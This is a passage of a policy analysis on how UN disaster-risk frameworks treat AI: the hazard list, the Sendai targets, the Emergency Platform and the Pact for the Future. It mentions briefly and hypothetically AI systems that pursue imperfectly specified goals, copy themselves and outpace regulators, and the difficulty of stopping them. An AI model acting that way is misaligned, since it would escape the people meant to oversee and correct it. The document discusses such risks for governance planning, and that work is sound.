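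The note calls climate change an amplifier and AI a "transformative process", because either can alter exposure and vulnerability as well as the hazard. In the flood example from the first section, a warmer climate might bring the severe flood once in 50 years instead of once in 100, which would double the expected deaths. An AI system that ran the town's pumps might lower the death rate for years and then raise it sharply by failing during the flood. Climate change and AI don't fit naturally into a list with one entry per hazard, because each can change every number in the calculation.

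Respondents never voted on AI or climate change, so neither has an agreement score, and the note doesn't give the number of people who raised them. Its discussion of AI draws mostly on the literature. Besides the military uses described earlier, it covers the design of deadlier pathogens and systems that fail to follow goals their makers expressed imperfectly. It also describes AI as an existential risk in itself, citing the thematic study by the Simon Institute. The survey is thus evidence that some disaster experts noticed a gap in the list, but not that they considered AI an existential risk. Their answers also date from no later than March 2023, which matters much more for AI than for volcanoes.

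### Ten shared characteristics, ten failures of governance

The paper uses the ten hazards, together with AI and climate change, to work out what dangerous hazards have in common, so that governments could prepare for a new one without having to predict it. It then matches each characteristic with a weakness in present governance and a past event that illustrates it. The ten hazards are not meant to be a complete list.

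| Characteristic of the hazard | Weakness in governance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth and self-propagation | Inadequate preparedness | Ebola in West Africa, 2014–2016 |
| Global geographical scope | Limited geographical reach | COVID-19 |
| Severe and rapid cascading impacts | Ineffective coordination | Fukushima, 2011 |
| Irreversible shifts in society and the economy | Systemic rigidity | Financial crisis, 2007–2008 |
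| Impacts beyond the capacity to respond and recover | Overwhelmed capacities | Hurricane Katrina, 2005 |
| Erosion of trust and cooperation | Fragile cooperation | Cold War |
| Uncertainty and complexity | Poor management of uncertainty | Deepwater Horizon oil spill, 2010 |
| Shared ownership between governments | Unclear shared responsibility | European migrant crisis, 2015–2016 |
| Technological origins | Pace mismatch | H5N1 influenza research, 2011 |
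| Emerging and driven by development | Lack of anticipation | Chernobyl, 1986 |

The Ebola outbreak is the clearest match. When cases multiply, each week of delay does more harm than the week before, so a response that would have been enough in the first month is too small in the third. The World Health Organization and the affected countries were slow to recognise the outbreak, which led to more than 28,000 cases and over 11,000 deaths. The organisation later blamed weak surveillance, limited resources and poor coordination. Money and staff could address all of these, so the example supports the authors' call for preparation. It is less useful as a guide to global catastrophe, because its death toll was tens of thousands of times smaller than the 10% threshold.

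In the H5N1 case, two research groups independently engineered strains of bird flu that spread more easily among mammals than the natural virus. Nobody fell ill, but scientists, policymakers and biosecurity experts argued over how to weigh the value of such research against the danger that someone might release or misuse a strain. The survey calls this a pace mismatch, since technology can advance faster than the rules and expertise needed to govern it. The order of events supports that description, because the debate began after both teams had succeeded, and a debate about whether to create a pathogen is far more useful before it exists. The example is also the closest to AI, where a few laboratories can create a new hazard while governments are still deciding who should oversee them.

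The financial crisis fits its row less well. The authors describe US regulators who largely kept to their existing policies in 2007 despite clear signs of trouble in the housing market and then the banks. This is a good example of rigidity, but the row pairs rigidity with an irreversible change in society, and the regulators' mistake came before any such change. The case is more useful as a warning about the limits of foresight, because the regulators had visible signs and the authority to act, so better forecasts alone might not have helped.

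The characteristics are the authors' inferences, and few of them fit every hazard. A volcanic eruption doesn't propagate itself and has no technological origin, and algal blooms rarely affect several continents at once. Global scope is almost part of the definition of a global catastrophe, so its inclusion is unsurprising. The ten characteristics are more useful as a checklist for an unfamiliar hazard than as a finding about known ones. A new AI system that could copy itself, cross borders and outpace its regulators would have several of them, which would be a good reason to examine it closely.

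The examples are also nearly all failures, and none is a crisis that a government contained. The authors would need to compare the two to learn which weaknesses matter most. A government may sometimes get lucky despite being unprepared, or fail despite being well prepared.

### Circuit breakers and the follow-up

The most practical idea in the note is the "circuit-breaker", an action that slows or stops a disaster while it is still growing. Stauffer and colleagues hope that studying escalation will reveal such actions, but they don't name any.

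A simple epidemic shows why timing matters. If each infected person infects two others, the tenth round of infection brings 1,024 new cases. If a measure after the fourth round, when there are 16 new cases, cuts the number that each person infects to 0.9, the tenth round brings eight or nine. In a volcanic winter, where the hazard doesn't multiply, a circuit breaker would have to interrupt a later step. For example, governments might agree beforehand not to ban food exports, so that a bad harvest does not become a famine in countries that import their grain. A circuit breaker for AI is harder to define, because someone would need both the ability to stop a system and the authority to do it in time.

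The authors want the organisations responsible for each hazard to write such actions into their operating procedures and contingency plans, and to test them periodically. They also argue that planning for realistic worst cases increases resilience to all disasters, including common ones. This is plausible for food reserves, backup communications and hospitals, but less plausible for measures against a single hazard, such as rules for pathogen research. A poor country might still have to choose between such measures and flood defences.

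The note recommends that central government should probably handle global catastrophic risks, because their scale would overburden emergency and disaster agencies. This seems sensible, but it limits what UNDRR can achieve, since those agencies are its usual partners. A national disaster office could also accept the whole note and still conclude that the work was not its responsibility.

The clearest follow-up was UNDRR's *Global Risk Dialogue*, a pair of online sessions in November 2023. The first, on 13 November, covered research, and its speakers included Stauffer, the UNDRR co-author Jenty Kirsch-Wood and academics from Glasgow and Cambridge. The second, a week later, covered national and international governance. Stauffer and Kirsch-Wood took part again, alongside Anne-Sophie Stevance, a co-author from the Science Council, and Barbara Carby, who used to run Jamaica's disaster office.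 The only two speakers from serving governments, a NASA disasters manager and a health attaché in Geneva, both worked for the United States.

UNDRR announced both sessions as discussions, not negotiations, and offers recordings of them but no written conclusions. The sessions do not appear to have produced any circuit breaker, procedure or government commitment. The note had a better chance of influencing the hazard list, because it offered the gaps on AI and climate change as material for the revision that UNDRR and the Science Council completed in 2025.

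## The UN hazard list and the Sendai targets, and how they treat AI

The Sendai Framework calls for governments to assess their exposure to "all hazards" but does not specify which hazards it means. A UN meeting in 2018 found that countries were mostly reporting natural hazards. UNDRR and the International Science Council therefore set up a working group in May 2019 to establish what the phrase covered. The group consulted more than 500 experts and listed 302 hazards in UNDRR's *Hazard Definition & Classification Review* (2020). AI was not among them, and the two bodies did not add it when they revised the list in 2025.

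### What the list is for

Each hazard on the list has a Hazard Information Profile, a short reference text with a definition, synonyms, units of measurement, relevant treaties, drivers and typical impacts. The profiles are mainly meant to get people to use the same name for the same hazard. If one province records a "mudslide" and its neighbour a "debris flow", the national disaster office cannot add up the losses.

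UNDRR and the International Science Council report that the list supplies the hazard names in the online Sendai monitor, where governments record their progress on the framework. According to the World Meteorological Organization's announcement *From heatwaves to cyber threats*, the list is also the basis for a new disaster tracking system that the organisation runs with UNDRR and the UN Development Programme. In the Maldives, officials matched local hazard terms to the list's profiles, reviewed which hazards concerned them most and used the results in the national disaster strategy for 2024–2030.

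An unlisted hazard is therefore hard to record. Suppose an AI system for dispatching ambulances fails and 12 people die. The official recording the event might choose "Critical Infrastructure Failure" or "Emergency Telecommunications Failure", or might not count it as a disaster. If similar systems failed in ten countries, the deaths could be recorded under several names, and nobody searching the database would find the pattern.

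UNDRR describes the list as a baseline of knowledge, not a prescription, so governments can still plan for hazards that are not on it. Hazards that are on the list can still get little attention. Technological risk, for example, was almost absent from the national reports to the midterm review.

### Three conditions for a listing

The things that can harm people are almost endless, so the working group included a hazard only if it met three conditions:

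1. it can affect a community;
2. it has a measurable extent in space and time;
3. preventive and reactive measures are available.

The group also left out complex human activities where it was hard to identify one hazard or a small set of hazards. It excluded combined and cascading hazards, and underlying drivers of risk such as climate change.

An earthquake meets the conditions easily. It can flatten a town, and seismometers record when, where and how strongly the ground shook. Governments can enforce building codes beforehand and send rescue teams afterwards.

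A laboratory-made pathogen also meets them, although its extent is measurable only once it has infected someone and doctors can map and date the cases. Laboratories can improve containment, and health services can trace contacts. The closest entry is UNDRR's *Biological Agents*, which covers microorganisms and toxins that someone produces and releases deliberately to cause disease and death. A strain that escaped by accident would not fit this definition. Officials could record the outbreak under a disease it resembled, such as pandemic influenza, but the database would then not show the laboratory accident. They might also misfile an attack, since according to the profile one may look like a natural outbreak.

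A general-purpose AI system, one that can perform many different tasks, is harder to judge. It could clearly affect a community, for example by failing while it controls a power grid, and that failure would have a place, a start and an end. But the same system may run in thousands of places at once, and some of its harms, such as slightly worse medical advice, may have no clear beginning. Developers can test a system before release and limit who uses it, and operators can switch it off or return to manual control. These measures may work badly, but the third condition requires only that they be available. International armed conflict is on the list even though nobody can reliably prevent war.

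A specific kind of AI failure would probably meet all three conditions, but "AI" as a general heading would probably fail the second and also fall under the exclusion of complex human activities. This agrees with the guess in the 2023 survey of escalating hazards that AI was missing because it covers too many hazards.

The third condition would also exclude any hazard that nobody knew how to prevent or contain. This is reasonable for a practical handbook, since an entry without advice is of little use to a disaster office. But it would keep an AI system off the list because people had lost control of it.

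### The 2025 revision

The revision began in August 2023, a month before UNDRR published the survey in which experts named AI as missing. Jenty Kirsch-Wood and Anne-Sophie Stevance, who co-wrote the survey, helped to lead the revision. The omission of AI was therefore probably not an oversight.

The preliminary report and UNDRR's 4 June announcement, *From heatwaves to cyber threats* (2025), both listed 282 hazards. The number was 281 by the online launch on 18 August, according to *UNDRR and ISC Launch Updated Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs)* (2025), a notice from the research programme Integrated Research on Disaster Risk (IRDR). Most of the reduction from 302 came from merging entries. The number of geological hazards, for example, fell from 35 to 25, partly because the revisers combined entries that differed only in what triggered the event. New entries include space debris, tunnel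 failure and Marburg virus.

The team for chemical hazards paid particular attention to the scale and frequency of past events. It gave ammonium nitrate a separate profile because of the number and size of the explosions it has caused. Phosphine, a toxic gas, lost its profile because accidents with it tend to be much smaller. This is a sensible way to choose between chemicals with long accident records, but a new technology would always rank low because it has no such record.

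The changes to the cyber entries matter most for AI. The old list had ten, although the revision report counts eight, apparently because it treats three of them as one. PreventionWeb's *Cyber Hazards* (2025) shows the seven that replaced them:

- malware;
- data breach;
- advanced persistent threat, in which a skilled and well-funded adversary pursues a target by several routes;
- denial of service;
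- supply chain attack;
- cyberbullying;
- social engineering, in which someone tricks a person into revealing information or doing something harmful.

Several of the old entries described failures that need no attacker, including outages, misconfigured software and hardware, and incompatible systems. Nearly all the new entries describe something one person does to another. The clearest exception is the data breach, which can happen by accident. An AI system that fails without being attacked therefore fits the cyber entries less well than it did before 2025. The internet of things, one of the ten hazards with escalation potential in the 2023 survey, no longer has its own entry.

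PreventionWeb's *2025 Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs) online reference* (2025), the complete list, had no entry for AI in June 2026. The revisers' summary of changes mentions none, and the annex that matches old codes to new ones has none among its biological, technological and societal hazards. PreventionWeb's *Malware* profile does mention AI, noting that attackers can use it to create malicious software that changes its own code to avoid detection. However, the profile's list of drivers includes software vulnerabilities, growing dependence on digital systems, the cybercrime economy and geopolitical tensions, but not AI.

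Jacot Des Combes (2025), who managed the latest revision of the UN hazard list, told a scientific committee in Beijing that the next revision would take place "in a couple of years" (*The 2025 Hazard Information Profiles Update*). The latest one took almost two years. If the next starts in late 2027 and takes as long, an AI entry could appear in about 2029, a year before the Sendai Framework expires.

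### Should AI be a hazard or a driver?

The best argument against an AI entry is how the revisers treated tsunamis. The old list had four tsunami entries, each for a different cause, such as an earthquake or an undersea landslide. The revisers merged them because a tsunami has the same characteristics and impacts whatever causes it. By the same reasoning, a blackout belongs under the existing "Power Outage" entry whether a storm, a worn cable or an AI system causes it. A separate AI entry could lead one official to record a blackout as an AI failure and another to record it as a power outage, which is the kind of confusion the list is supposed to prevent. It would be simpler to name AI in the "drivers" section of each hazard profile it affects.

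That reasoning works for tsunamis because a coastal town evacuates in the same way whatever caused the wave. With AI, the right response can depend on the cause. If a faulty model brings down one electricity network, the operators of any other network running the same model need to know before it fails there too. An engineer who treats the first failure as an ordinary blackout may never warn them. A faulty AI system can also keep doing damage until someone stops it, whereas the cause of a tsunami is over by the time the wave arrives.

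The list is also less strict about drivers than its rules suggest. It includes sea level rise, which is largely a result of climate change, as well as biodiversity loss and deforestation. It also includes "violence", a very broad human activity that the revisers call a "comprehensive hazard". They found that most societal hazards give no clear short-term warning, yet all nine are on the list. Leaving out AI only because it is broad or unpredictable would therefore be hard to justify.

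The revision created "chapeau" profiles, which give general information about a family of hazards so that not every member needs its own entry. The one on toxic gases, for example, covers gases that the list does not name. A chapeau for failures of AI systems could describe what such failures have in common without predicting each one. According to UNDRR's *Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs)* (2025), the new numbering leaves room for more hazards in each group, so an addition would not change the existing codes.

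Naming AI as a driver would do less for the record. The new profiles include a diagram of which hazards trigger others, but the revisers left out amplification, where one thing makes another more likely or more severe, and describe it in the text when they have information on it. Much of AI's influence would probably be amplification, as when it helps a criminal write malware that he would have written anyway. A description in the text may help planners, but statisticians can't use it to count the events in which AI played a part.

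Adding a narrow entry for failures of AI systems and also naming AI as a driver of other hazards, such as malware and biological attacks, seems better than doing either alone. The entry would cover cases in which the system itself goes wrong, and the driver label would cover cases in which a person uses AI to cause a hazard already on the list. The entry would have to be short and general, because developers would have replaced the systems described in a detailed 2025 profile well before the next revision. Its effect would also be modest, since it would give disaster offices a name for an AI failure and a reason to think about it, but no duty to prepare for one.

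### What the seven targets count

A hazard has little effect on the Sendai Framework's main measures of success until it has caused damage, even if its profile is perfect. Governments agreed on the framework's seven global targets in 2015, and these are usually referred to by letter.

| Target | Aim | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| A | Fewer disaster deaths per 100,000 people in 2020–2030 than in 2005–2015 | Losses |
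| B | Fewer people affected per 100,000, over the same periods | Losses |
| C | Lower direct economic loss relative to world GDP by 2030 | Losses |
| D | Less damage to critical infrastructure and less disruption of basic services by 2030 | Losses |
| E | More countries with national and local disaster strategies by 2020 | Preparation |
| F | More international support for developing countries by 2030 | Preparation |
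| G | Wider access to early warning systems and risk information by 2030 | Preparation |

For target A, countries count the people who died or went missing in disasters and divide by the population. This measure works well for frequent hazards, because a country that improves its flood warnings should see fewer deaths within a decade or so, and its government can show voters and donors the difference.

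For a catastrophe that has never happened, the count is always zero. Suppose, purely for illustration, that some technology has a 0.1% chance each year of killing 10% of the world's 8.2 billion people. The expected loss is:

0.001 catastrophes a year × 0.10 × 8.2 billion people = 820,000 deaths a year

This is about 19 times the reported average of 42,833 disaster deaths a year. Yet the chance that the catastrophe would not occur from 2020 to 2030 is 0.999^11, or about 99%. If it did not occur, target A would show the same result as if the risk did not exist.

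Target A would almost certainly not reflect a reduction in the risk either. If governments halved the yearly chance to 0.05%, they would prevent 410,000 expected deaths a year, almost ten times the number of recorded disaster deaths. If they spent the money on flood defences instead and saved 1,000 lives a year, Target A would show an improvement. A minister judged by Target A therefore has good reason to choose the flood defences.

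Waiting for better data would not help, because it would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to rule out a yearly chance of 0.1% with 95% confidence. That figure assumes the chance stays constant, which is unlikely for AI over even ten years. A catastrophe would appear in the data for the target only after it happened, and only if governments reported the deaths more fully than they did for COVID-19.

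However, there is a good argument for counting only real deaths. Recorded deaths may be incomplete, but other people can check them. The 820,000 depends entirely on a probability we made up. If governments could claim credit for reducing expected deaths, they could improve their results by exaggerating a danger and then announcing that they had reduced it.

Engineers can partly account for rare earthquakes by combining measurements of faults with the strength of local buildings to estimate the average yearly loss. The estimate includes losses from earthquakes that no living person has experienced. A similar estimate for AI would have little evidence behind it, because nobody has data on AI hazards comparable to a fault map.

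The preparation targets avoid this problem because a country can make progress on them before anything goes wrong. But a national strategy counts towards target E whether or not it mentions AI, so the target gives governments no particular reason to include it. When governments negotiate what follows the framework after 2030, they could ask each country to report whether it has named an office responsible for AI failures and whether that office has practised its response. Countries could answer both questions without estimating a probability. Some governments would probably name an office and give it nothing to do, but other countries could at least see which office to contact.

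### AI as a tool for early warning

UNDRR's own interest in AI is closer to target G. In *We can – and must – harness the power of AI* (July 2025), the head of the office, Kamal Kishore, called AI "no more than a tool to help us do our jobs better". He suggested a model to estimate, very soon after an earthquake, how much medical care and search-and-rescue work was needed. He also proposed faster alerts for lightning-prone places and quicker ways to trace the source of false information during an emergency.

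Kishore writes that AI has so far been used in disaster policy mostly to observe and predict hazards and, at best, to forecast their effects on the people and property in their path. These uses do not explain why poor families live on the flood plain, which he considers the deeper problem. He also warns that AI can learn little about marginalised areas where data on risk is missing or wrong. A warning system trained on such data might work worst for the people who most need it.

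The dangers he discusses mostly arise when something else damages AI or when institutions fail to adapt to it. Data centres need power, water and network connections, which a storm can cut off. If disaster agencies rely on AI and a disaster disables it, he expects failures could cascade and become catastrophic. He also points out that in many countries only the state may order an evacuation before a cyclone, though other sources of information are sometimes already faster and more accurate than the state. He wants officials to remain accountable for the decision whatever tools they use.

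The article does not discuss AI systems that cause disasters by themselves or that people use as weapons. It is one official's opinion piece, not a survey of UNDRR's work, but its emphasis matches the summary of the midterm review, which also recommended AI only as a tool. This emphasis is understandable, because better forecasts can save lives this year, and UNDRR has decades of experience with warning systems but no authority over AI companies.

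But using AI for warnings also creates a risk that the hazard list would hide. Suppose a national weather service relies on an AI model that predicts the wrong path for a cyclone, and a coastal town receives no evacuation order. The disaster database would record the resulting deaths under "Tropical Cyclone".

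## The Emergency Platform, the Pact for the Future and the UN Global Risk Report

Governments measure progress under the Sendai Framework mostly by the losses that disasters have already caused. In *Our Common Agenda* (2021), Secretary-General António Guterres looked for ways to act sooner, while a global crisis was still growing. He proposed an Emergency Platform, a set of procedures for bringing together governments, UN agencies, companies and experts when a crisis hit much of the world at once. Governments negotiated over the proposal for much of 2024 but dropped it from the Pact for the Future, which their leaders adopted that September. The Pact's opening lines do mention existential risk.

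### What Guterres proposed in 2021

Guterres gave three reasons for taking extreme risks more seriously: advances in technology, accelerating climate change and the rise of diseases that spread from animals to people. In the same passage, which UNDRR later used to introduce its Global Risk Dialogue, he warned that such risks were likely "on multiple, interrelated fronts". He then called for better definitions, and the briefing note on escalating hazards was one response.

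He also committed to setting up a "Futures Lab" inside the UN and issuing a Global Risk Report, neither of which seems to have needed governments' approval. The Emergency Platform did need it, because he wanted authority to act in a crisis and only governments could give him that.

*Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* (Hoffman, 2024), a brief for the Washington think tank the Stimson Center, reprints the original proposal. Under the proposal, a large enough crisis would trigger the platform automatically, whatever the cause. The UN would prepare by setting criteria for starting and ending a platform, lining up extra staff, naming contact points and holding regular exercises to find gaps. Guterres stressed that the platform would not be a permanent body, but it would still have counted as a standing procedure on our levels of adoption.

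The case for the Emergency Platform came largely from COVID-19. Governments and international organisations set up new schemes for sharing vaccines, but rich countries benefited far more than poor ones. Hoffman notes that only 2.3% of the vaccines from COVAX, the best-known scheme, went to places where the UN's humanitarian coordination office operates. Guterres concluded that the UN had agencies for particular kinds of emergency but nobody responsible for bringing everyone together when a crisis spread from health to trade, jobs and public finances.

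### How the platform would have worked

Guterres published a fuller design for the Emergency Platform on 9 March 2023 in *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (United Nations, 2023). At the launch, he described the usual response to such shocks as ad hoc, fragmented and improvised (China Daily, 2023). The brief defines a complex global shock as an event that severely disrupts the lives of a significant proportion of the world's population and has secondary effects across several sectors. The brief identifies two this century, the COVID-19 pandemic and the 2022 cost-of-living crisis. Hoffman adds the financial crisis of 2008–2009 as a third that shaped the idea.

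None of these came close to killing 10% of humanity. The platform was thus meant for events well below a global catastrophe, which should have made it easier to justify, since governments had recently lived through two of them. The brief lists seven kinds of shock that might come next:

- large climatic or environmental events;
- pandemics with knock-on effects;
- major events involving a biological agent, whether someone released it on purpose or by accident;
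- disruption to the movement of goods, people or money;
- destructive activity in cyberspace, or a breakdown in global digital connections;
- an event in outer space that disables critical systems on Earth;
- "black swan" events that nobody foresaw.

The biological entry is broader than the one on the UN hazard list, which covers only deliberate release. In the first days of an outbreak, the Secretary-General could have convened a platform without first establishing whether the cause was an attack or an accidental leak. Neither nuclear war nor AI has its own entry. An AI system that attacked computer networks would fit under the cyberspace entry, and other AI failures could count as unforeseen events. These omissions matter less here than on the hazard list, because Guterres wanted the platform to be "agnostic as to the type of crisis".

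The Secretary-General would have decided whether to convene an Emergency Platform after consulting the president of the General Assembly, the president of the Security Council "as appropriate", the national authorities concerned and the relevant international agencies. He would have weighed how severe the crisis was, how many people and countries it affected, how many sectors it involved, and whether an existing body could handle it. The brief sets no numerical threshold for any of these criteria.

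Guterres asked the General Assembly for standing authority to convene platforms "automatically", but the word is misleading because the decision would still have depended on consultation and judgement. The authority would have let him act without asking governments for a new mandate each time. This was still a substantial request, and it explains much of the resistance.

Once the Secretary-General had convened a platform, he could have invited leaders, shared data, pressed participants for money or policy changes, and reported on progress to the General Assembly, but he could not have ordered a government to do anything. UN agencies and international financial institutions would have reported to him on their part of the response while remaining answerable to their own governing bodies. Agencies would have lent staff under agreements signed in advance, and existing budgets would have covered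 the first costs. The platform would have run for a fixed period that he could extend.

Guterres could already do some of what the Emergency Platform was meant to do. In April 2022 he set up a Global Crisis Response Group on food, energy and finance, with six heads of state and government as its champions, and the General Assembly welcomed it the next month. The platform would have added a list of available experts, signed agreements and agreed protocols, all prepared in advance. That could save days or weeks in a fast-moving crisis, which is a real gain but a smaller one than the dispute over the platform might suggest.

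The design was poorly suited to the most extreme risks because severity and reach, the first two factors, mostly measure damage that has already happened, and a hazard that multiplies requires earlier action. If cases of a new disease doubled every five days, a Secretary-General who waited for 100,000 cases would act about 50 days later than one who acted at 100. Yet 100 cases in one city would not meet the brief's definition of a global shock. A platform might have helped the world through a bad pandemic, but it would probably have come too late to stop the spread, and in an existential catastrophe a better-organised response afterwards would be of little use.

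Guterres's original plan for regular exercises might have reduced this problem by showing officials how late their own triggers came. The 2023 brief's recommendations omit the exercises.

### How the platform disappeared from the Pact

Governments negotiated the Pact through a series of drafts during 2024. Germany and Namibia led the talks. The table shows what the Secretary-General would have done about complex global shocks under each text.

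| Text | Task for the Secretary-General | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Policy brief, March 2023 | Convene a platform under a standing authority | Consult first, then report to the General Assembly |
| Zero draft, 26 January 2024 | Develop protocols and convene a platform when a shock affects several regions | Respect sovereignty and leave other bodies' mandates unchanged |
| Second revision, 17 July 2024 | Develop protocols for platforms, with criteria for starting and ending them | Consult states and do not interfere with the Security Council |
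| Fourth revision, 13 September 2024 | "Consider approaches" to strengthen the UN's response | Stay "within existing authorities" and do not duplicate other bodies' work |
| Pact, 22 September 2024 | The same as in the fourth revision | The same |

The retreat came in two steps. The zero draft of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024) would have had governments encourage Guterres to write the protocols and convene a platform. The second revision, in July, would have had them ask him only for the protocols, though in more detail. This was arguably more useful for planning, since it called for explicit trigger criteria, which his own brief had left vague.

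The fourth revision of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024), published on 13 September, no longer included emergency platforms. The change seems to have surprised people who had followed the talks closely. On 5 September, Hoffman still predicted that governments would agree to some coordination mechanism, and thought the harder questions would be about triggers, money and political will.

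The drafters also made smaller changes in the same direction. The July draft would have upheld the Secretary-General's role to "coordinate the whole multilateral system", but by September they had changed this to "promote the coordination" of it. They also added that an armed conflict "does not by itself constitute a complex global shock", although its effects might spread to several sectors. Disaster officials had similarly excluded war from the definition of a hazard in their 2016 terminology.

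### The objections and the replies

The successive safeguards show what worried governments, though not which governments raised each point. The clearest worry was sovereignty. A government in a crisis might not want the Secretary-General to assemble foreign leaders, banks and companies to discuss it. Guterres replied in his brief that each state would keep the main responsibility for people on its territory, but he offered only to consult national authorities, not to obtain their consent. By July the negotiators had added "national ownership and consent" to the principles for any response. That protects countries from unwanted interference, but it could slow the response to a laboratory accident if the government responsible denied the accident.

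Governments also feared that the platform would duplicate existing work. The World Health Organization already responds to epidemics, and the UN has an office to coordinate humanitarian aid. Supporters answered that a platform would handle high-level politics and leave the technical work to these agencies. This reply is only partly convincing for a pandemic, because health officials might still spend the first week working out who was in charge. It is much stronger for shocks that have no lead agency. Guterres pointed out that the arrangements for several possible shocks were weak or did not exist. If the UN has no response to a worldwide AI failure, for example, a platform would not duplicate one.

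The most sensitive issue was the Security Council. A Secretary-General with standing authority could have convened governments over the effects of a war while a veto kept the Council from acting on the war itself. The brief presents the platform as support for the Council and the Assembly, with no role in their decisions. However, Hoffman lists the veto among the reasons the UN fails to respond to large crises, so some supporters liked the platform partly because it could act during a deadlock. That gave a permanent member reason to dislike it. The sentence on armed conflict looks like an attempt to settle the matter, and the phrase "within existing authorities" goes further by ruling out any new powers.

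Another complaint was about fairness. Hoffman expected China and the G77, the main group of developing countries at the UN, to argue that a crisis would count as global only when rich countries suffered too. Debt and inflation have done great harm in poorer countries without prompting a comparable effort. Even if that is true, supporters could answer that the poorest people suffer most from global shocks and so have the most to gain from a better response. The complaint was a poor reason to delete the whole idea, because better criteria might have addressed it and the July draft asked for criteria.

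Supporters included many governments and some civil society groups. Schmidt (2023), in *Summit of the Future Multistakeholder Consultation*, spoke in favour on behalf of the Quakers a week after the brief came out. Hoffman thought most member states valued the idea. But broad support may not be enough at the UN, where negotiators usually seek wording that nobody will block, and a few determined opponents can outweigh many mild supporters.

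The episode also complicates Maxime Stauffer's argument to the midterm review that institutions pay for prevention only after a disaster. Guterres's brief gives several examples of disasters that led to reform. Humanitarian agencies reorganised after the Indian Ocean tsunami and the Haiti earthquake, and Ebola led to a new emergencies programme at the World Health Organization. But in 2024 governments remembered COVID-19 and still declined to create a general procedure. They seem more willing to repair the part of the system that has just failed than to prepare for a crisis of unknown type.

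### The sentence on existential risk

The summit opened in New York on 22 September 2024 with the outcome still uncertain. During the final weeks, governments had repeatedly broken "silence procedures", under which a text stands unless someone objects by a deadline. Russia then proposed a last-minute amendment, co-sponsored by Iran, Syria, Venezuela, Belarus, North Korea and Nicaragua. *Summit of the Future Highlights* (Mwangi, Bullon-Cassis and Davenport, 2024) reports that Russia complained of a lack of transparency in the talks and a breach of the sovereignty and equality of states.

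Congo, speaking for the African group, opposed the amendment with support from Mexico and Cameroon. Seven countries voted for it, 143 opposed it and 15 abstained. Russia objected to the Pact as a whole, and negotiators had removed the Emergency Platform before the vote. The non-binding Pact then passed by consensus, according to Dialogue Initiatives' *An Uncertain Summit, Amidst an Uncertain Future for the UN*. Russia and Argentina later distanced themselves from its commitments (Global Policy Forum, 2024).

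In the second paragraph of the United Nations' *The Pact for the Future* (2024), heads of state and government write that they face "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make". This moved existential risk from reports by UN officials into a text adopted by states. The sentence also attributes many of these risks to human decisions, whereas disaster policy began with floods and earthquakes, which people can make worse but seldom cause.

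The paragraph doesn't define existential risk or give an example, which probably made it easier for governments to agree. In the zero draft, the phrase "an existential threat to humanity" referred to nuclear weapons, and military AI and biological risks had separate paragraphs. At the summit, Samoa, speaking for small island states, described the threat they face from climate change as "existential". A nuclear-armed government, an island state and an AI researcher can each read the paragraph as referring to a different danger, but none of them can cite it as proof that governments share their view of which risks are existential.

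States' leaders adopted a definition of complex global shocks close to the one in the 2023 brief. It covers shocks that affect a significant proportion of countries as well as people, and that require a response from the whole of government and society. The Emergency Platform never got beyond a secretariat report, although some form of it came within about ten weeks of adoption.

Some accounts of the Pact suggest that more survived. Africanews' *UN General Assembly approves blueprint to foster global unity* (2024) lists measures "to mount an immediate and coordinated response to complex shocks" among its contents. In the Pact itself, governments asked the Secretary-General to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response. A reader of the news report could easily believe that they had agreed on a mechanism.

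Governments adopted two annexes with the Pact: the Global Digital Compact, which promised a scientific panel on AI, and the Declaration on Future Generations. Guterres had prepared for the declaration with a policy brief launched on the same day as the one on the Emergency Platform (Kosolapova, 2023). Concern for people not yet born is one of the main reasons philosophers give for treating extinction as worse than other disasters, since it would prevent all later generations from existing. The declaration has the same standing as the Pact, so governments can cite it, but it creates no legally enforceable duties.

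### What happened after the summit

The Secretary-General's office is responsible for following up the request on global shocks. According to the UN's progress tracker, *Action 54(a)*, the office had met two deadlines by mid-2025. It set up an internal task team by 30 April and, by 30 June, wrote a short paper that maps the existing mechanisms, covers definitions and sets out how to involve governments. Its next step was to consult member states in the last quarter of 2025.

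These are sensible first steps, and mapping who already does what would answer the complaint about duplication. But the tracker gives no deadline for a protocol, an exercise or trigger criteria. The July draft would have required protocols and criteria, while a discussion is enough to satisfy the adopted text. The internal task team prepares options but has no signal to act on, so it is not a standing procedure either.

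Funding will affect the outcome. Mwangi and colleagues report that on the day of the vote, the UN Secretariat told governments that Guterres would submit proposals on the resources the Pact would require in 2025 and later years. The original platform would have relied on borrowed staff and existing budgets, which made it look cheap but also makes the arrangement fragile. Agencies that are cutting posts have few people to lend, and budget cuts may well coincide with the crisis the platform is supposed to manage. Even the modest version would need a few dedicated officials to keep the contact lists and protocols up to date.

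World leaders plan to review the whole Pact at the start of the General Assembly's 83rd session, in 2028. They could then ask what the consultations produced. By that point four years will have passed since the Pact's adoption, which is a long time for risks from AI and engineered pathogens.

### The UN Global Risk Report

Guterres had more success with the other half of his plan. In March 2024 the United Nations (2024) began a survey on global risks with an institute for the public understanding of risk at the National University of Singapore. The UN planned to publish the results before the summit that September to inform the discussion. The International Environment Forum's *UN Global Risk Report 2024* (2025) announced the report's release on 3 July 2025, more than nine months after governments had adopted the Pact.

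The United Nations' *Global Risk Report* surveyed more than 1,100 people from government, industry, civil society and academia in 136 countries about 28 risks. The researchers drew these risks from a review of over 40 earlier reports and sorted them into societal, technological, economic, environmental and political categories. The report's website defines a global risk as an event or condition that would do significant harm to "a large portion of humanity and ecosystems". This definition is much broader than that of a global catastrophic risk and specifies no death toll.

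Respondents rated how important each risk was and how well prepared international institutions were to manage it. Importance combines likelihood with severity, according to the chart website Voronoi. The researchers then used both ratings to identify "global vulnerabilities", important risks that institutions are not ready for. This improves on the 2023 survey of escalating hazards, in which respondents said only whether a hazard could escalate. A government choosing where to spend money needs to know both how serious a problem is and whether someone is already dealing with it.

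Dawn's *UN risk report warns world is unprepared for future crises* counts eleven such vulnerabilities, from every category except economic. Environmental risks rank highest in importance, with inaction on climate change and large-scale pollution near the top. The UN's summary singles out false and misleading information as an extremely important risk for which the world is less prepared.

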